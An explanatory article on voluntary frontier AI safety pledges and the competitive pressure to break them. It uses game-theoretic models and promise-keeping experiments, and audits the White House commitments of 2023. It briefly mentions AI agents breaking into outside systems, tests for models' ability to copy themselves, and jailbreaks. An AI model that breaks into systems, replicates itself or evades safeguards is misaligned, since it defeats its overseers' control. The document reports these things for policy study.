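# Voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments under Competitive Pressure

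## What companies have promised, and why rivalry tests the promises

Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI systems to limit the dangers those systems pose. The companies have promised, among other things, to test models before release, publish the results, guard the models against theft and, in extreme cases, withhold a model altogether. No law required these promises, and a company that breaks one usually faces no consequences. An early example is the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. The most recent joint promise is an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

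A company that spends six weeks testing a model before release earns nothing from it during that time, and the engineers and computers running the tests are not building the next model. If every developer does this, none falls behind, but a company that does it alone may lose customers and investors to one that does not. Much of the benefit of a safer model, meanwhile, goes to people who will never buy anything from the company.

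In its charter, OpenAI said it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Eight years later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI said within days of one another that AI development needed to slow down. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), two Associated Press reporters identified the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump. In theory, any of these companies could have slowed its own work. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for a stock market listing (OpenAI had put its own off for the year), and the White House did not want to lose its lead over China.

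Even a few weeks' delay matters to AI companies. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking them to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the voluntary review period was cut to 30 days, from 90 in the previous version of the order. Politico counted the change as a victory for the industry.

### The terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though each pledge defines it differently. The pledge that companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit defined it as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, archived by AGORA, 2024). The models that qualify change over time, and OpenAI's GPT-4, which qualified in the summer of 2023, no longer does.

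A *voluntary commitment*, or pledge, is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and that carries no set penalty if broken. In July 2023, for instance, seven companies promised in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to "red-team" their models, which means having staff and outside experts attack a model to find dangerous behaviour.

*Self-binding* means acting now to make it harder or more damaging to change course later. For example, in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. These are independent assessors who have offices, access badges and company laptops, and who monitor its safety practices from inside. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. A company with embedded evaluators can still skip a test, but they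 will see it do so unless it removes them first. OpenAI's charter is less binding. In it, the company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter sets no penalty for breaking this promise, so the main deterrent is that the promise is public.

*Competitive pressure* is the gain a company expects from dropping a safety measure because of what its rivals do or may do. Say a company has planned six weeks of tests and hears that a rival will launch next Tuesday. The competitive pressure is the sales it expects to save by launching early. A monopolist would also save money by testing less, but that saving is not competitive pressure. A broken pledge is not by itself evidence of competitive pressure, because a company may also break a pledge through neglect or because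 the government that asked for it has lost interest.

*Defection*, a term from game theory, means failing to take on a burden one has pledged to take on. For example, a company defects if it promises six weeks of testing but launches after one week. The term applies whatever the motive, and some companies that defect may have good reasons.

### The promises so far

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). In November 2023, governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists those who took part.

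Around the same time, companies began to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess severe risks and what they will do when a model poses them. Most rely on risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set in advance, at which the company must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a framework if they had not already done so, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

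The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Axios), but it has no legal force, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

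| Date | Pledge | Who promised | To whom | What | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI charter | OpenAI | The public | To stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that nears AGI first | OpenAI |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; nine more by July 2024 | US government | Eight commitments, among them red-teaming, security for unreleased models and public reporting | White House; Wang and colleagues |
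| November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | Ten national governments and the European Union | To collaborate on testing next-generation models | UK government |
| From 2023 | Company safety frameworks | Single companies, such as OpenAI | The public | To measure severe risks and act at stated thresholds | UK government |
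| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies at first | UK and South Korean governments | To publish a framework before the next summit, in France; in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model | AGORA |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Trump administration | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, a board committee | Hindustan Times |

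The companies missing from each row matter as much as those listed, because a pledge burdens only the companies that sign it. Microsoft joined the 2023 pledge and the Seoul pledge. Its chief executive attended the 2026 White House meeting, but the company did not sign the Accord. Of the four joint pledges, only Seoul's had a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, among its initial signatories. A pledge does little to reassure a company worried about a foreign rival that has not signed it.

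### Five ways a pledge fails

A company might promise to test each new frontier model before release for its usefulness in making biological weapons, and to hold the model back if it crosses a published threshold. The plainest failure is *open breach*, where the company releases the model without the test or despite a result over the threshold. This is probably the rarest kind of failure, because it is the easiest to see and the hardest to explain.

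A *missed deadline* is harder to judge, because the company can say the test is still coming. After Bletchley, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024, nearly six months later, that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. A delay can defeat this kind of promise entirely, since a pre-release test is of no use after the release. A promise with a date is easier to judge. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the White House announced dates for parts of the Accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They were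 more guarded about the board committee, which they "will aim to" have meet by the January date.

With a *narrow reading*, a company follows the wording of a promise but avoids the burden. The White House pledges show how much the wording of one clause can matter. Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier". The companies that joined in September signed a different clause, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covers models more powerful than the company's own previous best. Suppose a company that trails its rivals, and so has strong reason to hurry, releases a model that beats its own previous best but not the leader's. The September clause would require red-teaming, while the July clause would let the company skip it without breaking a promise.

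A company can avoid breaching a commitment by *rewriting it before it binds*. If the company sees that its next model will probably cross the threshold, it can raise the threshold while the model is still in training. It can also add an exit clause that lets it relax the rule if, for example, a rival releases a similar model without safeguards. An auditor who compared each release with the policy in force that day would find full compliance, and would need the old versions of the policy to notice the change.

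The last kind is *compliance nobody can check*. Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 White House pledges had no monitoring mechanism, and that companies had promised to publish evidence only for the commitment on public reporting. The researchers had to score each company on what it disclosed, so a zero could mean either that the company had done nothing or that it had not disclosed what it did. The government's 2026 early-access scheme is a more extreme case. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, policy advocates urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind his June order. While the framework remained confidential, outsiders could not tell what participating companies had agreed to, let alone whether they had complied.

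A company has not broken its pledge just because nobody can check its compliance; it may have done everything it promised. But its rivals cannot rely on the pledge. If one developer cannot see whether another is running its promised tests, it has no reason to count on the other taking on the burden of testing, so the pledge does not ease the competitive pressure on either.

### When a revision is not a defection

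Rewriting is the most contested of the five, because companies can have honest reasons to revise. A test may turn out to measure the wrong thing, or a threshold set in 2023 may make little sense for the models of 2026. Some revisions make a policy stricter. Under the Seoul pledge, signatories' approaches "may evolve", provided that they explain the changes publicly. OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, highlighted this emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science" when she welcomed the pledge. A signatory that changes its framework and publicly explains why appears to have kept its pledge. Similarly, the White House pledges of 2023 were to last only until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, so a company that let them lapse then would not be defecting.

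A company defects from a commitment, rather than honestly revising it, when the change lets it escape a burden it had agreed to bear. Raising a threshold a week before a launch that the old one would have blocked looks like defection, even if the company publishes a careful explanation, whereas replacing a weak biology test with a harder one does not. Many cases fall in between, such as replacing a fixed rule to halt with a duty to weigh the risks. In those cases, the timing is informative, and so is whether the stated reason would have been just as good if no rival had moved. A company that invokes an exit clause it had published from the start has not broken its commitment, though competitive pressure has still changed what it does.

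### Keeping a pledge and being moved by it

Two questions follow for any evidence about these promises. Did the company keep the pledge? And did the pledge cause the conduct?

A company can keep a safety pledge that has no effect on its behavior, or break one that still leads it to do more testing. It keeps a testing pledge if it tests for at least as many weeks as it promised. The pledge's effect is the difference between the weeks of testing it does and the weeks it would have done without the pledge. If a company has always tested for six weeks because its business customers insist on it, then pledges six weeks and continues as before, it keeps the pledge, but the effect is zero. A second company, which would otherwise have done no testing, might promise six weeks and do three. It would break its pledge, but the pledge would have produced three weeks of testing.

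The second question is harder because nobody can observe *T*₀. We have to infer how the same company would have acted if it had never signed. Answering the first question requires a clear promise and access to the facts, which exist even though they may be hard to get.

Some evidence suggests that *T*₀ was not far below *T* for some of the pledged measures. The White House signatories described red-teaming as "essential for building successful products", which is a reason to do it with or without a pledge. Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen companies report what their models can do, and attribute this to market forces. They scored the first seven signatories at 69.0% on average and the September group at 44.6%, and suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap mostly reflects which companies chose to sign early, rather than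 the effect of signing.

Such pledges can still have value. A company that would have tested anyway in 2023, with a comfortable lead, might not do so in 2026 with a rival a month ahead. As the pressure rises, *T*₀ falls, and a pledge that made no difference for years could begin to matter. A pledge may also influence other companies, as when Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic on embedded evaluators.

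The strongest evidence would therefore come from comparing two companies under the same pressure from the same rival, one with a pledge and one without. Few such pairs exist, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in all four of the joint pledges in the table, which leaves hardly any leading Western developer without a pledge to compare them with.

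## Theory and experiments on when costly promises hold

In a laboratory, researchers can let some people make a promise, prevent others from making one, and compare how much each group cooperates. The AI industry offers almost no such comparisons. Several economists have run these experiments, building on an older theory about what makes a promise believable.

### Promises that cost something to break

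Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can announce that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has little reason to believe him, because he would still gain by paying $19,000. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described how the buyer could make his limit credible. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A forfeit of $1,000 would be too small, because the buyer would still come out ahead at a price of $18,000, and the seller could hold out for it.

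The essay, which later became a chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*, argues that people can gain by making some of their own options worse. The buyer does this to beat an opponent, but the same method lets people make promises to a partner. Schelling's example is the "right" of a corporation to be sued. No company wants to be sued, but one that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money, because lenders could not force it to repay.

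Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if it changes nobody's payoffs. The buyer's announcement is cheap talk until he makes the bet. A safety pledge is cheap talk if a company that breaks it is no worse off than if it had acted the same way without pledging.

Most AI companies have staked their reputations, rather than money, on their pledges. Schelling thought reputation a powerful means of commitment and sometimes the only one, but it works only if other people know both what was promised and what happened afterwards. Sometimes they can't know what happened. If a country agrees to stimulate its exports "as much as possible", for example, nobody can measure whether it has complied. The parties may then have to settle for a cruder measure that they can observe, such as a specified rise in exports. Similarly, six weeks of testing is a crude measure of care, but outsiders with access can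 check how long the testing lasted.

Another problem with making a promise to a third party is that the third party can release the promiser from it. In the house example, the seller could offer the holder of the bet a modest sum to cancel it. A government to which companies have made a pledge can release them without any payment, simply by losing interest.

### The condition for keeping a pledge

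Consider a company that has pledged six weeks of tests before every release and is deciding whether to skip them this time. If it keeps the pledge, it earns its normal profit *K* on this release, and its future dealings with rivals are worth *V*₁. If it skips the tests, it earns an extra *G* by launching early. But there is a probability *p* that someone detects the breach, in which case the company loses *L* in customers, staff, fines or political goodwill. Its future dealings with rivals are then worth only *V*₂, because they are less willing to hold back for its sake. The two options are worth:

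- Keep: *K* + *V*₁
- Defect: *K* + *G* − *p* × *L* + *V*₂

A company that cares only about its own returns keeps the pledge if the first is at least as large as the second. *K* appears in both and cancels out. Writing *F* for *V*₁ − *V*₂, the value of continued cooperation that it would lose by defecting, leaves:

***p* × *L* + *F* ≥ *G***

*F* is not multiplied by *p* because rivals do not need proof of a breach to stop cooperating. A suspiciously early launch may be enough. If rivals could learn of a breach only when the public did, *F* would have to be multiplied by *p* too, and secrecy would weaken both deterrents. Schelling described this part of the condition in words, arguing that many agreements hold only because each side values the immediate gain from cheating less than the future agreements it would lose.

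All the numbers in the following table are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Case | *p* | *L* | *F* | *G* | *p* × *L* + *F* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals level | 0.4 | 150 | 80 | 100 | 140 | Keeps |
| Rival a month ahead | 0.4 | 150 | 30 | 200 | 90 | Defects |
| Rival ahead, detection twice as likely | 0.8 | 150 | 30 | 200 | 150 | Defects |
| Rival ahead, loss three times as large | 0.4 | 450 | 30 | 200 | 210 | Keeps |
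| Rival ahead, both *p* and *L* doubled | 0.8 | 300 | 30 | 200 | 270 | Keeps |

In the first case, the company keeps its pledge by a margin of 40. Then a rival moves a month ahead. *G* doubles, because each week of testing now loses customers to a better product already on sale. *F* falls, because the company expects less from an arrangement that leaves it in second place. The company now defects, although its managers, its pledge and the penalty for breaking it have not changed.

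The effect of better detection depends on how much the company stands to lose. With *L* at 150, even certain detection would raise the left-hand side only to 180, still short of 200. An embedded evaluator, who raises *p*, may therefore change little unless somebody acts on the evaluator's reports. A large penalty also deters little when detection is unlikely. A 1% chance of losing a billion dollars deters a company no more than a certain loss of ten million. Because *p* and *L* multiply, doubling both works better than tripling either one, and *p* cannot exceed 1 in any case.

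Signing a pledge can affect conduct by changing these terms. A company that skips tests it never promised may get some bad press. If it had promised them, *L* is probably larger, because the press can also report that it broke a promise.

### Who is tempted most

A company with a one-year lead gives up little by testing for six weeks and benefits from the current order, so its *G* is small and its *F* is large. A company one month behind has a large *G*, because skipping the tests might put it in front, and a small *F*, because continued cooperation would keep it behind. A company three years behind may also have a small *G*, since six weeks would not bring it close to the front, although it may have less of a reputation to lose. By this reasoning, the temptation is greatest for a close follower, and probably next greatest for the leader just ahead of it, which could lose its lead by waiting.

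In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, also expected close rivalry to make cooperation harder. They cited a formal model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which front-runners take more risks when a competitor is close behind. But they cautioned that being first may not be worth much. A follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries followers have had the better position. If the same is true in AI, *G* is smaller for everyone, and it is less puzzling that a developer would keep a costly promise.

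Caution about AI can make a pledge harder to keep. Askell and colleagues observe in a footnote that a company could release a system it considers worse than nothing if it believes a rival's system would be worse still. Its *G* then includes the harm it thinks it is preventing. So two companies that each sincerely believe the other is reckless could both break their pledges on safety grounds.

A promise to yield to a rival, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, is an extreme case. The company gives up almost nothing when it makes the promise, since the rival may not exist yet. When the promise applies, *G* is everything the company has been working towards. *F* may be close to zero, because if the rival's system settles the race, there are no later rounds in which the company could be rewarded for yielding. *L* also shrinks, since a company that expects to win everything has less to fear from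 angry customers. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Once free, the prisoner has every reason to talk. Both know this, and they may search desperately for a way to make the promise binding and fail to find one.

Companies could still gain by exchanging such promises early, before anyone knows who will be in front, because each might turn out to be the one that benefits. But the promises are hard to sustain. One remedy that Askell and colleagues mention is an agreement to share the economic gains from winning. A company that keeps part of the profits when it steps aside gives up less, so its *G* is lower. Schelling's remedy was to break large promises into small ones. If two people each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars provided the other does, whoever pays second is tempted to cheat.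 If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment. It is hard to see how a company could step aside in instalments, but rivals could start with joint safety research or shared tests and learn how far they can trust one another before they have to keep a larger promise.

### Why a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma

A promise with no penalty would be hopeless if competition over AI safety were a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Askell and colleagues accept that competition could lead companies to cut safety work until hardly anyone gains from winning, but they say this is "far from a foregone conclusion."

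They start from a game with two companies, each of which either cooperates, by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, or defects. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone, and *d* when both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *t* (they use *p*, which has another meaning above), it should cooperate when:

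*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b* > *t* × *c* + (1 − *t*) × *d*

They draw five factors from this. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rival to do the same (a higher *t*), if it gains more from mutual cooperation (a higher *a*), if it loses less by cooperating alone (a higher *b*), if it gains less by defecting alone (a lower *c*), and if mutual defection would be worse for it (a lower *d*). The factors affect one another. For example, a company that thinks the dangers are exaggerated sees little harm in defecting, so a more cautious rival trusts it less and also fears more harm if that company gets ahead.

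The prospect of future cooperation can change the game. Suppose the payoffs, again invented, are *a* = 10, *b* = 2, *c* = 14 and *d* = 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting yields more whether the rival cooperates (14 against 10) or defects (5 against 2), so no amount of trust makes cooperation worthwhile. Now suppose the companies will meet again, and a company that exploits a cooperating rival loses *F* = 6 in future cooperation. This lowers *c* from 14 to 8 but leaves *d* unchanged, because two companies that are both defecting have no cooperation left to lose. A company now prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that its rival will too, which here means whenever *t* is above 0.6.

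The game has become a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each will go after the stag if confident enough that the other will too. Askell and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have this structure. The main problem in a stag hunt is trust, which companies can build by being open about what they are doing. They can also lose it quickly, because one company's distrust gives the other a reason to distrust it in return.

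*F* protects a pledge only while the company still believes that others are keeping theirs. If an outside penalty, imposed by customers or courts, lowered a defector's expected payoff by 6 whatever its rival did, *c* would fall to 8 and *d* to −1. Cooperating would then be the better choice even for a company certain that its rival would defect.

How well the argument applies to AI depends on whether there will be later rounds. Askell and colleagues concede that if AI progress is fast enough, the race may be closer to a game played once, which would weaken companies' reasons to cooperate. They also acknowledge that their model is too simple, because real companies can cooperate to different degrees, may defect without meaning to, and may be unable to tell whether a rival is honouring an unclear agreement. The paper contains no data on what AI companies do, and Askell and colleagues present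 it as the start of a research programme. It does show that a company trying to excuse a broken pledge has to address the payoffs as well as point to its competitors.

### What promises do in the laboratory

Under the keep-or-defect condition, a promise has no effect if *p*, *L* and *F* are all zero. Charness and Dufwenberg tested almost exactly this case in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). They put students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, into anonymous pairs that played once. Player A could stay out, in which case each player got $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, then B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it came up one. A was not told what B had chosen, so an A who got nothing could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a one.

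B therefore gained $4 by defecting and faced no punishment or future dealings with A. Even so, 44% of the Bs chose to roll when nobody could send a message. When B could first write A a note, 67% did. The researchers then raised the payment for staying out to $7, which gave A less reason to trust B. In that version, notes from B increased the share of Bs who rolled from 25% to 49%. Notes from A to B made no significant difference.

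Most of the notes that mattered were promises. Among the Bs who could write, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of promising, because people who already plan to cooperate lose nothing by promising to. The rise of 22 to 24 percentage points when notes were allowed is better evidence, because the researchers, not the students, chose which sessions allowed them.

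*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to rule out the possibility that people kept their promises to look good to the experimenters or other onlookers. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, so people's reasons for keeping their word seem to have been internal.

Charness and Dufwenberg attributed promise-keeping to guilt, because a promise raises the other person's expectations and people dislike letting others down. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people also care about keeping their word for its own sake. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchange short messages in pairs. The computer then picked one student in each pair to make the same choice as B, now in euros. Before the choice, he gave half of the choosers a new partner. These choosers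 knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner, but the new partner did not know about it and so expected just as much. Among choosers who had made a promise, 73% rolled for the person they had promised, but only 54% rolled for a stranger who had received the same promise from someone else. That is close to the 52% among unswitched choosers who had promised nothing. Expectations alone could not explain the difference between 73% and 54%.

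The students in Vanberg's experiment treated inherited promises much like no promise at all. This may matter for AI companies, because a chief executive can leave and the successor inherits a promise that somebody else made. But a new chief executive also takes over an organisation with staff and records, and has reasons to protect its reputation that the students lacked.

Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of published prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that a model of pure self-interest usually failed to explain the results, especially the role of language in encouraging cooperation. Across such studies, the chance to meet and talk raises cooperation by about 40 percentage points on average, a much larger effect than Charness and Dufwenberg found with written notes.

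Penalties also increase cooperation in the laboratory. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 187 effect sizes and found that punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations. But in an experiment by Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), where people decided how much to contribute to a common pot, communication raised contributions more than punishment did. Only communication left people significantly better off once the cost of punishment was counted.

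In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced the free-form notes with a ready-made promise that B could send or not. Participants then behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. A promise seems to have little effect unless people put it in their own words, or at least add some of their own. This is a concern for joint pledges, because the companies sign a ready-made text.

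### From students to companies

The condition leaves out a motive the students had, which is the discomfort of breaking one's word. If *M* stands for that discomfort, a person keeps a promise when *p* × *L* + *F* + *M* ≥ *G*. For many of the students in Santa Barbara, *M* was evidently worth more than $4, but nobody knows whether it would be worth $200 million to a board of directors.

The average student there took home about $16. Cooperation doesn't necessarily disappear as the sums grow, since according to Sally the self-interest model is wrong about even the direction of money's effect. But no laboratory experiment can match the stakes of a frontier model release, and extrapolating from a $4 temptation to one of many millions is mostly guesswork.

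The more serious problem is that a company cannot feel guilt. Different people may sign the pledge, run the tests and set the launch date, and each can tell themselves that someone else made the decision. A manager who insists on keeping a costly promise can be overruled or fired. The experiments also lacked rivalry. Player B could be generous without helping a competitor, whereas a developer that delays a launch by six weeks may lose customers to its main rival.

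Companies, however, are not anonymous, and they deal with each other repeatedly. They have reputations to protect and employees who may resign or talk to journalists. The experiments tested promises without these pressures, so they cannot rule out a larger effect when the pressures are present. They do show that talk without enforcement can change what people do, at least when the temptation is small. An unenforceable pledge can therefore have some effect, but the experiments are weak grounds for relying on one when a rival is a month ahead.

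### Rigid rules and room to revise

A safety pledge that leaves no way out is harder to break without consequences, but it is also risky, because the people who write it know little about the models it will apply to. In 2019, Askell and colleagues described the ability to identify and measure the harms of particular AI systems as "extremely limited". A rule fixed with so little knowledge can do harm as well as waste money. It might keep the safety staff busy with a minor danger while they neglect a serious one, or hold back a model that would have been useful in defending against attacks. A company that expects to be stuck with its mistakes will also promise less to begin with.

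Rival companies can misread one another, and if each answers every apparent breach by dropping its own safeguards, one misunderstanding could end their cooperation. Askell and colleagues, drawing on Axelrod's work on repeated games, note that some forgiveness can prevent this.

The company decides when to use the discretion it has been given, and it is most likely to want it when *G* is high. Schelling advised people making threats to leave themselves as little discretion as possible, because the other side can see the loopholes and will expect them to be used. In 1950, for example, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. The announcement lacked credibility because the agency had not settled what each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added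 or subtracted anything. A safety framework that commits a company to act if it judges the risk unacceptable has much the same defect. Schelling also noticed that people who want to back down look for a new interpretation of the old commitment, preferably one that their opponent will accept.

To extend the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose the promised tests turn out to be useless in one release out of ten, and running them anyway costs the company 100. The right to waive them saves it 10 per release on average. But if outsiders can no longer easily tell a waiver from a breach, *p* might fall from 0.4 to 0.2, which reduces the deterrent by 30. If its rivals are level with it, the company still keeps its pledge, but by a margin of 10 instead of 40, so a much smaller advance by a competitor would lead it to break the pledge.

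So some room to revise is rational, but it matters a great deal who may revise and when. Schelling suggested handing a commitment to an agent whose instructions are hard to change, or whose own rewards depend on carrying it out. An outside body that had to approve each waiver might fill this role, provided it did not share in the profits from an early launch. Schelling also doubted the wisdom of drawing a single line and threatening a drastic response to anything beyond it, and the same doubt applies to promises. Rivals may not believe that a company would abandon a finished model at a single threshold. If the company instead promises extra tests at a first level, a restricted release at a second and a halt only at a third, it can show that it means the later promises by keeping the earlier ones.

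Delaying when changes take effect could also help. If changes to a framework applied only to models whose training had not yet begun, a company would find it harder to tailor them to a launch it was about to miss. The drawback is that a bad rule would stay in force for the model already in training, which people are about to use.

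## Wording and audits of the White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

A company risks little by breaking a promise worded so loosely that nobody can tell a breach from compliance. AI companies have made two sets of joint safety pledges at the White House, one in 2023 and one in 2026. Four researchers have scored every company that joined the first set, producing an unusually detailed record of what outsiders can find out about those pledges. The first deadlines for the second set fall at the end of December 2026.

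### The eight commitments of 2023

The July 2023 commitments fill three pages under the headings of safety, security and trust. The text contains no test of whether a company has done enough, so readers have to infer one from the wording, which Wang and colleagues reproduce clause by clause.

Two of the commitments concern safety. In the first, companies promised to red-team their models for every major public release within scope, using both their own staff and independent experts. They also promised to give "significant attention" to a list of dangers that includes biological weapons, hacking, bias, a model's control of physical systems and its ability to copy itself. A company would keep this promise if, for each major release, it ran an organised exercise that involved both groups of testers and covered the whole list. But the wording sets no minimum amount of testing and does not require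 a company to act on bad results, so a developer could spend one afternoon on each danger, release the model anyway and still claim to have kept the promise.

The second commitment is to "work toward" sharing information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to join a forum that develops safety standards. Joining a forum is easy to verify. Sharing the information would require a standing arrangement for passing on what a company had not published, but a company that has promised only to "work toward" sharing can claim progress without one.

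The security commitments begin with model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. To keep this commitment, a company would have to restrict access to staff who need it for their jobs, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a secure environment. These duties are fairly definite, but outsiders can rarely see whether a company performs them. The commitment covers proprietary and unreleased weights, so it no longer applies to a model once the company publishes that model's weights for anyone to download.

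Companies also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their systems. They can meet this commitment either by setting up a new bounty, contest or prize, or by adding their AI systems to an existing "bug bounty" programme, which pays people for finding flaws.

The other four commitments are meant to earn public trust. One is to mark audio and visual content from the company's public systems, for example with a watermark, and to provide a tool that can recognise that content. It does not cover text. It also applies only to systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark, so a company that is slow to develop one postpones the duty. Another commitment, the only one of the eight that a company has to keep in public, is to publish reports on what each model can do, where it fails, what it should not be used for, and how it performed in safety tests, except for results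 that would be irresponsible to disclose.

The last two commitments are much vaguer. Companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Almost any large company does something under each heading, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach. The companies also promised to support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, to help train students and workers, and to help citizens understand AI. A lasting programme in each area would presumably fulfil these promises.

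Few of these promises would put a company at much of a disadvantage in a close race. But thorough red-teaming can delay a release, tight security slows down the engineers who work with the weights, and a candid report reveals a model's weaknesses to rivals. Watermarks, bounties and training courses cost money, but a developer can pay for them without delaying a launch.

### Which models, which companies and for how long

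The July 2023 text covered only models beyond "the current industry frontier" and listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a model is released. If it means July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and most new models from large developers would have exceeded it within a few years. If it means the day of release, the threshold rises whenever a more capable model comes out, and only the leading company has to test its models.

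The September text instead requires red-teaming when a new model is stronger than the company's own best model. This covers a developer that is catching up, but it creates other problems. If the leading company released a cheaper model that was slightly weaker than its best but still stronger than anything its rivals sell, it would not have to red-team that model. A small developer whose best model is far behind everyone else's would have to run the full set of tests for each improvement.

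Eight companies joined the original seven in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. All sixteen made essentially the same promises, although their businesses are very different and some largely do not develop models.

The commitments were to last until regulation replaced them, but the text does not specify whose regulation. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the pledges, so they still seem to be formally in effect. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that several states have since passed laws on transparency and incident reporting. A company could argue that these laws have replaced part of its pledge, and nobody is responsible for deciding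 whether it is right.

### What journalists found after a year

For the first anniversary of the 2023 pledges, in July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the article as finding evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and publishing results. The article relied mainly on the companies' brief replies, along with comments from outside researchers.

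Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed developers for the website AI Lab Watch, told the publication that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the 2023 text lists that danger. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

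Stein-Perlman thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The commitments were worded vaguely enough to allow the bounty programmes that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran, which excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. According to a whistleblower, staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. If that is right, OpenAI rushed testing to meet its launch date, but it did not obviously break its White House pledge, which sets no minimum for testing.

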